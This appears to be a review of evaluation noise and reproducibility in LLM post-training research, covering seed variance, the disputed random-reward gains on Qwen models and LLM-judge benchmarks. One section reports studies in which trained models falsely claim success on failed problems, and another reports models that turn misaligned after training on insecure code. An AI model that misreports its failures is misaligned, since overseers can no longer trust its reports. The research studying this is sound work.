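A model usually samples its answers, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have chosen, and the model might have scored higher or lower on a different selection. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so the same recipe produces a somewhat different model each time.

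For a model that has finished training, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the model answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in sampling the answer. The term $\mathrm{Var}_x[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]]$ is question noise, which is large when some questions are much harder for the model than others. The term $\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]]$ is answer noise, which is large when the model often gets the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. Dividing their sum by the number of questions gives the variance of the benchmark score.

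AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, is a popular test of reasoning models. Each year's benchmark has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that has a true accuracy of 30% and answers each question once could easily score 20% or 40%, because the standard error of its score (the typical distance from the true accuracy) is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/30}$, or about 8 points.

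Averaging several evaluation runs removes only part of the uncertainty in a score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports ten runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on AIME 2024. The average score was 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The questions were the same each time, so this variation is answer noise, which comes only from differences in the model's answers. At that accuracy, the total standard error of a single run is 8.26 points, which leaves $\sqrt{8.26^2 - 4.8^2}$, or 6.7 points, for the choice of questions. Averaging ten runs reduces the answer noise to 1.5 points but doesn't change the 6.7 points, so the total falls only to 6.9.

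Question noise matters less when two models answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. Wang therefore recommends comparing models question by question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach significance if researchers ignore the pairing and sample one answer per question. Either pairing or averaging over several answers per question lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Some question noise remains. If two models each repeat their own answers on every run and get 50 and 52 out of 100 questions right, rerunning the test changes nothing, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

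With training included, the variance of a method's average score is roughly

$$\sigma_{\text{questions}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{training}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answers}}^2}{SK}$$

for $S$ training runs, each evaluated $K$ times. Since $K$ appears only in the last term, no number of repeated evaluations can make up for having trained the model once.

### Small gains on small benchmarks

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME 2024 (30 questions), the AMC 2023 competition (40 questions) and MATH500 (500 problems). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figure is very unlikely to be a standard deviation and is more likely the gap between a model's best and worst run. If answers vary independently, the standard deviation on AIME's 30 questions is at most 9.1 points, and the largest in the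 paper's main results is 9.0. Even so, a score from a single AIME run could be off by several points in either direction.

Scores also vary with the hardware. Across five clusters with different GPUs and memory, one 1.5B model's average score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points, and a 7B model's by up to 6. Different hardware can round numbers differently, and a single changed token can alter the rest of a long solution. Some of the gap is probably chance, however. If each average covers ten runs, as most of the study's AIME results do, its standard error is about 2 points, and the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically be 4 or 5 points apart even on identical machines.

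The researchers then re-evaluated published models under one protocol. Seven of these had been trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning to improve at mathematics. The table shows their AIME scores over ten runs, with standard deviations, and their gains over R1-Distill in points. The numbers in brackets are the standard errors of the gains, which are calculated from the standard deviations and cover only answer noise.

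| Model | AIME 2024 score | Gain, AIME 2024 | Gain, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 0.2 (2.4) | −1.0 (2.1) |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 1.0 (2.1) | 2.4 (2.6) |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 2.6 (2.9) | 0.4 (2.4) |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 3.3 (2.4) | 1.7 (2.1) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 6.0 (2.3) | 1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 7.6 (2.0) | 4.7 (2.0) |
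| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 (2.6) | 8.0 (2.1) |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that the gains on AIME 2024 lie within the baseline's own variation and that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. The table supports this for the three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported strong gains. But that variation is between single evaluations of the baseline, R1-Distill. A lucky run of R1-Distill can match the new models, which is a good reason to distrust papers that report one run. The ten-run averages are more precise. STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 times its standard error and FastCuRL's is 3.7 times, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain either.

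STILL-3 loses most of its gain on the 2025 questions, and FastCuRL loses some. The researchers attribute such drops to overfitting to older benchmarks. They may be right, but each year has only 30 questions, so a modest real improvement could also show up in one year and not in the next. Larger effects are easier to confirm. OpenThinker, a 7B model trained with SFT on a larger model's written-out reasoning, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, while the comparable Qwen model scored 12.3% and 7.3%.

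For small benchmarks, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation runs, with the mean and standard deviation reported. They also advise researchers to

- standardize hardware and software, and release the code, prompts and model outputs
- tune sampling settings such as temperature for each model, then keep them fixed across tasks
- allow enough tokens for a long solution and use the prompt format the model expects
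- accept mathematically equivalent answers instead of requiring an exact match.

All this advice concerns evaluation. The table contains one trained model per recipe, and ten careful evaluations of each model don't show whether repeating the training with the same recipe would give the same result.

### Training the same model again

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new datasets to raise the accuracy. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The models answered the same questions and always gave their most probable answer, so the spread came from training. It was larger than every difference between single runs that they had been trying to explain, and they withdrew five conclusions. They estimated the training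 variation at roughly twice the ±3.4-point error from having only 1,000 questions.

They also calculated how many training runs per method, $n$, it takes to detect a true difference $\Delta$ nine times out of ten, at the usual 5% significance level, when runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$:

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken 11 runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken 40. They lacked the resources for either. These run counts are very uncertain because $\sigma$ was estimated from only three runs. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the 6.3-point effect might need as few as 3 runs or as many as 400. The spread also comes from one bad run, in which 41% of the answers lacked the requested final line, compared with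 10% and 3% in the other two. Occasional failures like this are a different problem from steady noise of 4.4 points, but either can distort the results of a paper with one run per method.

Reinforcement learning runs have mostly agreed more closely. The OpenThoughts-Agent project, in which university groups train models to carry out computing tasks, compared three runs of an 8B model with only small differences, such as the learning rate or the step at which training stopped. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* that the average scores differed by 1.6 points on the benchmarks used during development and by 2.0 on others. They also evaluated one of the models twice, and its two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 on one with only 50 tasks. Evaluation noise therefore probably accounts for most of the variation on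 individual benchmarks.

The project compared eight data sources for reinforcement learning. The best averaged 21.7% and the next best 17.4%, a gap about twice the run-to-run spread. The bottom six were within 2.1 points of one another, so another set of runs could well rank them differently.

Three more studies from 2026 repeated reinforcement learning runs. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two SFT datasets as preparation for GRPO on a model that reads images. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) varies the tests that determine the reward for a program. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately gave a programming model some wrong rewards.

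| Study | Training | Runs per setting | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT, 35B mixture-of-experts model | 3 | 4.4 |
| Raoof and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for agents, 8B | 3 | 0.8 and 1.0 |
| *PRIOR* | GRPO, 7B | 3 | 0.2 and 1.1 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning for code, 7B | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning for code, 32B | 3 | up to 0.5 |
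| Plesner and colleagues | GRPO for code, 8B | 4 and 6 | 1.3 and 1.9 |

A standard deviation of one or two points matters because many papers report effects that are also small. In *PRIOR*, the better dataset scored higher in all three runs, by 2.1 points on average, but a $t$-test on those runs gives a $p$-value of about 0.08. Plesner and colleagues found that the model lost less than one point when they inverted the rewards for 20% of the answer groups. Their 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so they don't claim that noise at this level is harmless. Each of their runs took about 64 GPU-hours.

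The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts a single seed for measuring how much faster a system runs, but not for demonstrating a two-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning. Repeated runs also have to actually differ from one another. Li's runs at first shared the same data order, so they did not.

### Behaviour that the reward leaves open

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains for accuracy. Alignment research often concerns behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, which can be much less stable than accuracy. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied whether models admit it when they fail to solve a problem. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. They first used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to report its failures, then trained it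 with GRPO, rewarding only correct solutions.

Across 20 training runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of problems and admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures. The admission rate had a standard deviation of 19 points, 3.9 times that of the solve rate. In OLMo-2-1B, a model from another family, the admission rate ranged from 7% to 90%. Failure reporting was also unstable across 19 runs of a 7B model, in which false claims of success made up 2% to 59% of failures, and across eight runs of a 32B model that reported failures because the prompt asked it to. The solve rate also varied more in these larger models.

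The researchers fixed the seed and the order of the data and changed only how the software divided each batch for the GPU, yet admission rates ranged from 19% to 85% across six such divisions. The division makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it changes the rounding. Five repeats with the same division were identical to the last bit. So another group with the same code and hardware could reproduce an admission rate perfectly and might still get a different rate on a different GPU.

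Feng and colleagues suspect that training doesn't specify such behaviour precisely enough. They tested this by adding a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question," to the SFT data without any rule for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. The results for the Greek models are consistent with this explanation. Their training data consistently showed reasoning in Greek, and all three runs reasoned in Greek even though their accuracy differed by almost eight points.

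Suppose a paper trains one model with each of two methods and finds that one model admits 80% of its failures and the other 45%. With a standard deviation of 19 points, two runs of the same method would differ by at least 35 points about one time in five. By the formula above, detecting a true difference of 20 points would take about 19 runs per method. One run per method is therefore weak evidence that a training method makes models more honest about failure, even when the difference looks large.

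Feng and colleagues found no comparable spread in smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models, and puzzles with checkable answers may not represent ordinary use. They also reduced the spread by penalising models for moving away from the starting model, but only on failed answers in the right format. The standard deviation of admissions fell from 19 to 9 points for the 1.5B models and from 28 to 9 for the 7B models. With the penalty, the 1.5B models solved fewer problems and the 7B models solved slightly more. The researchers recommend measuring any safety behaviour that matters across several training runs, alongside accuracy.

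Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code may give harmful answers to unrelated questions, also depends partly on the seed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with two seeds each. Compared with training on secure code, training on insecure code caused significant misalignment on both seeds in two models and on only one seed in three others. A group that trained any of those three models once could have reported either the effect or its absence. The models may have differed less between seeds than this suggests, because the non-significant run in all three also shifted toward misalignment. For Llama 3.1 70B, the drop on a ten-point alignment scale was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other.

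### What independent runs have in common

Better measurement removes some of the apparent disagreement between training runs. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that some mathematics problems are unlearnable, meaning that models occasionally solve them but reinforcement learning hardly helps. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times with GRPO and listed the hard problems after each run. Two lists from different runs shared 75% of the problems that appeared in either. Two evaluations of a single model, each with 32 answers per problem, produced lists that shared only 80%. Evaluation noise alone therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as there was between training runs. The broader pattern was more consistent than the lists, as the model improved on the supposedly unlearnable problems in all five runs, at about a third of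 the rate for the learnable ones.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) offers stronger evidence that independent runs have something in common. Duan collected 18 post-trained versions of two 1.5B models, most of them public checkpoints from different groups, and sampled 64 answers per problem from each. Duan then checked whether the same problems improved in every run, looking only at problems the original model solved at most about 10% of the time.

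To measure agreement, Duan divides the runs into two halves, averages the gain on each problem within each half, and computes the correlation $r$ between the two sets of averages. For two equal halves, the reliability of the average over all runs is

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

and $\sqrt{R}$, the noise ceiling, is the highest correlation with that average that one can expect from any prediction made before training. If $r$ is 0.68, for example, $R$ is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.9. For runs from unrelated groups, the ceiling was 0.89 with R1-Distill-1.5B and 0.90 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Part of this agreement arises because every gain subtracts the same estimate of the original model's accuracy. With separate estimates for the two halves, the ceilings fall to 0.80 and 0.84, which is still high.

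Hochlehnert and colleagues had also tested the models from four of the five unrelated runs on R1-Distill: Open-RS3, STILL-3, FastCuRL and DeepScaleR. It is hard to tell from 30 AIME questions whether some of them improved at all. The runs show a common pattern when tested on 156 problems with 64 answers to each, even though the groups used different data and algorithms.

But the high ceilings apply to averages over many runs. In a single run, the shared pattern accounts for only 28% of the variance in gains between problems for R1-Distill and 36% for Qwen2.5-Math. Sampling noise accounts for another 5% and 7%, and the rest is specific to the run. One run therefore predicts poorly which problems a recipe will fix, though it predicts better than the alternatives Duan tried. The gains of one checkpoint correlated with those of a new run at 0.52 and 0.34 for the two models, while the best signal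 from the original model alone reached 0.36 and 0.17.

The pattern doesn't carry over from one starting model to the other. On problems that both models could sometimes solve, the average gains of the R1-Distill runs and the Qwen2.5-Math runs correlated at only 0.25. A finding about which problems reinforcement learning fixes can therefore hold across groups, datasets and algorithms but not across starting models.

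## Disputed reinforcement learning results on Qwen models

In 2025 several papers reported that reinforcement learning improves a model's mathematics even when the reward carries little or no information. Most of the evidence came from Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, which has published their weights but not their training data. The most surprising claim was that random rewards work almost as well as correct ones. Another group soon reproduced this result, but researchers still disagree about the cause. Much of the gain probably arose because the prompt made the starting model score below its real ability. The effect also varies with the model, benchmark, algorithm and seed.

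### Rewards by coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a public set of mathematics problems and varied only the reward. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points from a baseline of 49.4% (the first release reported a gain of 28.8 points). Assigning rewards of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability, still raised accuracy by 21.4 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer added 24.1 points, and training on a single problem with its correct answer added 26.0.

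The model's high rate of correct answers doesn't seem to explain why random rewards work. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalized ones are too, and the updates should cancel out on average.

Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points on AIME 2024 from random rewards, compared with 15.3 from correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

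Shao and colleagues suggested that training brings out a habit the model already has. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, which it could not run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% contained code. But if every answer had used code and been right 60.9% of the time, the gain would have been only 11.5 points. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score to 64.4% without training, while the same words lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The researchers present code as one example of such a habit rather than a full explanation.

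### A low starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, the paper that proposed training on one example, and three that reward a model for being confident in its own answers. They trained no models, but compared the papers' starting scores with those in Qwen's official releases and in standardized evaluations. Most of the papers' scores were much lower. Hochlehnert and colleagues, for example, had measured 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Papers on two other training methods, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, report 64.8% and 63.6%.

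The choice of starting score greatly changes the gains in *Spurious Rewards*:

| Reward | Score after training (%) | Gain from 49.4% (points) | Gain from 64.3% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| One example | 75.4 | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in the required format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

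Measured from the higher starting score, random rewards produce less than half the gain that correct rewards do, rather than almost three-quarters. Chandak and colleagues suspected that unsuitable prompts, faulty answer extraction and poor sampling settings had caused the lower starting score. They argued that if a better prompt can produce the same improvement, the training has not taught the model to reason better.

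One reader objected that a better evaluation might add the same 15 points to the trained model, leaving the gain at 21. Checking this would require evaluating both models in the same way. The critics agreed, but said that to their knowledge the papers' authors had not released the trained models. Shao and colleagues have since published theirs, along with evaluation scripts. They warn that reproducing their exact scores requires using the same type of GPU and dividing the test into the same batches.

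A better prompt probably would not raise the scores of the trained and untrained models equally. If a model scores badly because it handles the prompt format poorly, and training fixes this, a better prompt will help the trained model less. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the training in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found evidence of this. Qwen's official chat template, the text that marks a user's turn and the model's reply, sharply lowers the score of the base model, which never learned to use it. Training with random rewards raised the score only to about what the untrained model achieves without the template. Shao and colleagues themselves reported a similar effect in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, where an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points on MATH-500 compared with Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards.

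Still, the 64.3% starting score is open to question, because Qwen's developers reported 55.4% on the full MATH test set, with four worked examples in the prompt. If the 500 problems are typical of that set, their selection gives a standard error of only about two points, so prompts and settings probably account for much of the difference. The critics showed that the original evidence was insufficient, but they did not establish how large the gain is.

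### Test questions in the training data

*Reasoning or Memorization?* also tests whether Qwen saw the benchmark during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the model, it completed none of the questions word for word and answered 2% correctly.

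This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many of the MATH-500 questions, but it does not show that memorized answers caused the gain from random rewards. To test that, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on them, while random rewards gave unstable results in two trials and no reliable gain. The researchers conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical ability, explains the original result.

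But the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than being new. Many have answers with long decimals, so an exactly right answer is rare, and the researchers had to replace the usual reward of 0 or 1 with a score for closeness:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer and $b$ is the correct one. Long calculations may also give the model fewer chances to use a habit that helps with competition problems. Random rewards could fail here for these reasons even if contamination played no part in the earlier gains.

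### An algorithm that favours likely answers

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues examined whether the training algorithm could explain the performance changes seen with random rewards. Every model earns the same random reward on average, so an algorithm that estimates the direction of improvement without bias should leave average performance unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms. RLOO and REBEL, which follow this direction closely, kept performance flat. PPO and GRPO, which use shortcuts to make training more stable, changed it considerably. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

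The researchers then tested the algorithms without language or mathematics, using a two-armed bandit. In this toy problem, a program repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms, and receives a reward. Both arms gave the same average reward, so there was nothing to learn. The older algorithm REINFORCE showed no preference, but GRPO drifted towards the arm it was more likely to choose at the start.

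A feature called clipping can produce such a drift. GRPO can make several updates from one batch of choices, and clipping limits how far these updates move the probabilities. With a common limit of 0.2, rewards stop raising a choice's probability once it is 1.2 times what it was at the start of the batch. Penalties stop lowering it once it falls to 0.8 times that value. Suppose the program starts a batch by choosing arm A 85% of the time and arm B 15%:

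1. Coin tosses reward some choices and penalize others. This has no effect on average, but in a single batch it moves the probabilities a little by chance.
2. The limits for B are 12% and 18%. Above 18%, rewards for choosing B stop counting but penalties still do, so B's probability tends to fall back. Below 12%, only the rewards count, and it tends to rise again.
3. The limits for A are 68% and 102%. No probability can exceed 100%, so clipping of A's updates never pushes A down. If A falls below 68%, clipping pushes it back up.
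4. B's limits work in both directions, while A's work only in A's favour. Over many batches, this tilts the program towards A.

In a language model, the arms correspond to possible next tokens. If the model already tends to write Python or recall a memorized solution, the same tilt could strengthen that tendency. The clipping explanation is therefore compatible with contamination, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues use it to explain how random rewards bring out memorized answers.

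The bandit shows that the bias exists, but not that it is large enough to add 21 points. In the example, A's limit matters only if A's probability falls by 17 points within one batch. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derived bounds on the bias and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. They found that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, but that this alone does not make them more accurate.

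Experiments without clipping have not settled the matter either. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three different ways, the gain disappeared from their main runs. With other seeds, however, accuracy without clipping sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A few runs therefore can't show how much of the average gain is due to clipping.

Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They propose that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. This explains why random rewards do less harm to strong models, but it explains less clearly why those models improve. Some of the models they tested had been trained on the outputs of other models, so their results need not contradict the failures on ordinary Llama models.

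### When the surprising results hold

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested several of the surprising claims together. Their hypothesis was that such methods work when the model can already do the task. They measured this by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If $c$ of $n$ samples for a problem are right, the estimate for that problem is

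$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the score is the average over all problems. With 2 right answers out of 16, for example, pass@1 is 12.5% but pass@8 is 77%. A model can therefore do badly on single attempts and still be able to solve most problems.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles, using a method closely related to GRPO. The tasks fell into three groups. Qwen was strong on mathematics, but its training data probably included the test questions. Both models were strong on two types of puzzle, Operation and Counterfactual, with no sign of contamination. Both were weak on most other puzzles, and Llama was also weak on mathematics. The table gives some of the results in percent. "Confidence" means training the model to be more certain of its own answers, without an external reward.

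| Model and test | Ability before training | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Confidence | One example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong, probably contaminated | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 70.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen, Operation | strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 67.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 38.3 | 30.3 |
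| Llama, Operation | strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 69.2 |
| Llama, SynLogic | weak | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Correct rewards helped in every row. On SynLogic, a collection of many puzzle types, they added 41 points for Qwen and 20 for Llama, while training on confidence or on one example brought no improvement. Anyone who tested these methods only with Qwen on MATH-500 could have concluded that correct rewards hardly matter. To test the one-example claim, the researchers chose the example using the original paper's method, but two randomly chosen examples worked almost as well for Qwen on MATH-500, with scores of 58.7% and 63.0%. Training on one puzzle improved performance on other puzzles of the same type but not on different types.

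The improvement on Operation is good evidence that contamination isn't necessary for such gains, but it doesn't rule out low starting scores as an explanation. Qwen scored just 27.2% on Operation before training, although its pass@k was high, and rewarding only the answer format raised its score by 10 points. So some of its gain may have come from learning how to present an answer.

The pattern also has exceptions. Training on confidence improved Llama's mathematics score by 5.8 points, almost as much as correct rewards did, although Llama was classed as weak in mathematics. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 8.7 points on SynLogic, where it was also considered weak. On Counterfactual, where both models were considered strong, rewarding incorrect answers lowered both models' scores. The results table gives one number per setting and no measure of spread. The Operation scores are all multiples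 of 0.4%, which suggests a test of 250 questions and a standard error of about three points. Llama's 8.8-point gain from random rewards on this test is therefore less certain than Qwen's 26.4-point gain.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train versions of OLMo-2-7B, a model whose training data are public. The model's developers had saved these versions during its original training. The researchers then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Random rewards had little effect until mid-training, a stage in which the developers add selected, task-focused data to a model that has mostly learned from the web. After that, some runs improved greatly.

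In one experiment, a model from the end of pretraining and another from early in mid-training were each trained 16 times, on identical answers with identical random rewards. With answers written by the earlier model, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers written by the later model, the earlier model gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both models, so the theory of Chen and colleagues can't by itself explain the difference.

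The runs behind these averages varied widely. The later model started at 13.5%, and its best run reached 80.0%, although the average gain in that group was 4.5 points.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked for worked mathematics and a final answer in a set format, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned to solve problems from meaningless questions. Training probably made it more likely to use skills it already had when it saw the instruction. This fits both the idea that training amplifies existing habits and the criticism of starting scores.

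### Later versions

Shao and colleagues have changed their interpretation more than their numbers. The June 2025 paper left the exact mechanism to future work. The revised version of February 2026 keeps the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points but explains them mainly by clipping, and it states that large gains from random rewards on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, recommends testing new methods on several model families and using spurious rewards as a control, since an experiment gives no reason to credit a new reward that does no better than a random one.

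*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause as an open question because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the original result with the same setup. But it can disappear with a different algorithm, seed, model or test, so it is not robust as a general claim about reinforcement learning.

Many people drew the broader lesson that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, but it is also unclear whether this holds for frontier models. The June 2025 paper limited the idea to the amounts of computation used in open post-training projects. Lambert, a co-author, expects reinforcement learning to teach new behaviours when developers use far more computation, as he explains in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

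### Relying on one model family

Qwen was a sensible choice for any single university group because its models were open, good at mathematics and quick to improve with reinforcement learning. But so many groups chose it that their papers could support one another while sharing the same flaw. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods on ten models. One method trained the model on a single example, and the other rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts. Both consistently worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the others. Testing a result on a Llama or OLMo model would therefore have been a much better check than testing it on a second Qwen model.

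Unknown training data make even a good experiment hard to interpret. Lambert suspects that Qwen's developers trained on questions with the same wording as those in MATH but with different numbers. The model stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in familiar problems, but so would a model that had learned the method properly. Lambert admits that nobody can be sure without the data.

University researchers made many of the doubtful claims and also did most of the work of correcting them. Shao and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, showed in their first paper that the effect largely failed outside Qwen. Groups at Fudan University, Zhejiang University and the University of Toronto, among others, led the later tests. Open weights made these tests possible, and some took little computing power. Comparing published starting scores required no training, and anyone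 can give a model half a question and see whether it completes the rest. But only Alibaba can check directly which benchmark questions were in Qwen's training data.

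## Tests of the language models used as judges

Papers on preference training usually rely on an LLM judge, most often a commercial model, to decide which of two explanations or emails is better, because no program can check this the way one could check the mathematics answers in the Qwen disputes. Several groups that tested such judges in 2026 found that a judge's average over hundreds of prompts can separate models of clearly different quality, but that its individual verdicts are much less stable. In one test, a fifth of the verdicts changed when the same judge ran again. Companies also retire the models that researchers use as judges, and after that nobody can reproduce the scores.

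### From verdicts to scores

Three benchmarks are especially common in papers on post-training. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists the original settings of all three and describes a software library that runs them.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Fixed opponent | Original judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | none | GPT-4 | grade from 1 to 10 |
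| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | probability that the new answer is better |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | one of five levels |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | one of five levels |

The MT-Bench score is the average grade. On AlpacaEval 2, the judge picks the better answer with a single token, and the score for each prompt is the probability of the token for the new model's answer. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts, the win rate is their average, 60%.

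Early versions of AlpacaEval rewarded models for writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, published in 2024, introduced a correction that most papers now report. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{new answer wins on prompt } x) = \sigma\big(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x + \phi\, d_x\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the new model's general advantage over the opponent, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $\psi$ measures how much difficulty affects this model's chances. The last term contains the difference in length, $d_x$, and its influence on the judge, $\phi$. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with $d_x$ set to zero. Suppose the first two terms add up to −1 and the length term is 0.6. The predicted chance of winning is then 40%, but it falls to 27% when the length term is set to zero. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction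 raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

The correction can change what a paper concludes. For example, in experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO's lead over DPO was much larger without it. The correction may also remove some deserved credit, since an answer can be longer because it contains more useful detail.

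On Arena-Hard, the judge first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then rates one of the two answers being compared as much better or slightly better, or calls a tie. It does this twice, once with the answers in each order, because judges tend to favour one position. Yorke (2026) explains in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that a "much better" verdict has the weight of three wins and a "slightly better" verdict that of a single win, while each model gets half a win for a tie. Version 2.0 also corrects for length and for formatting such as headings and lists.

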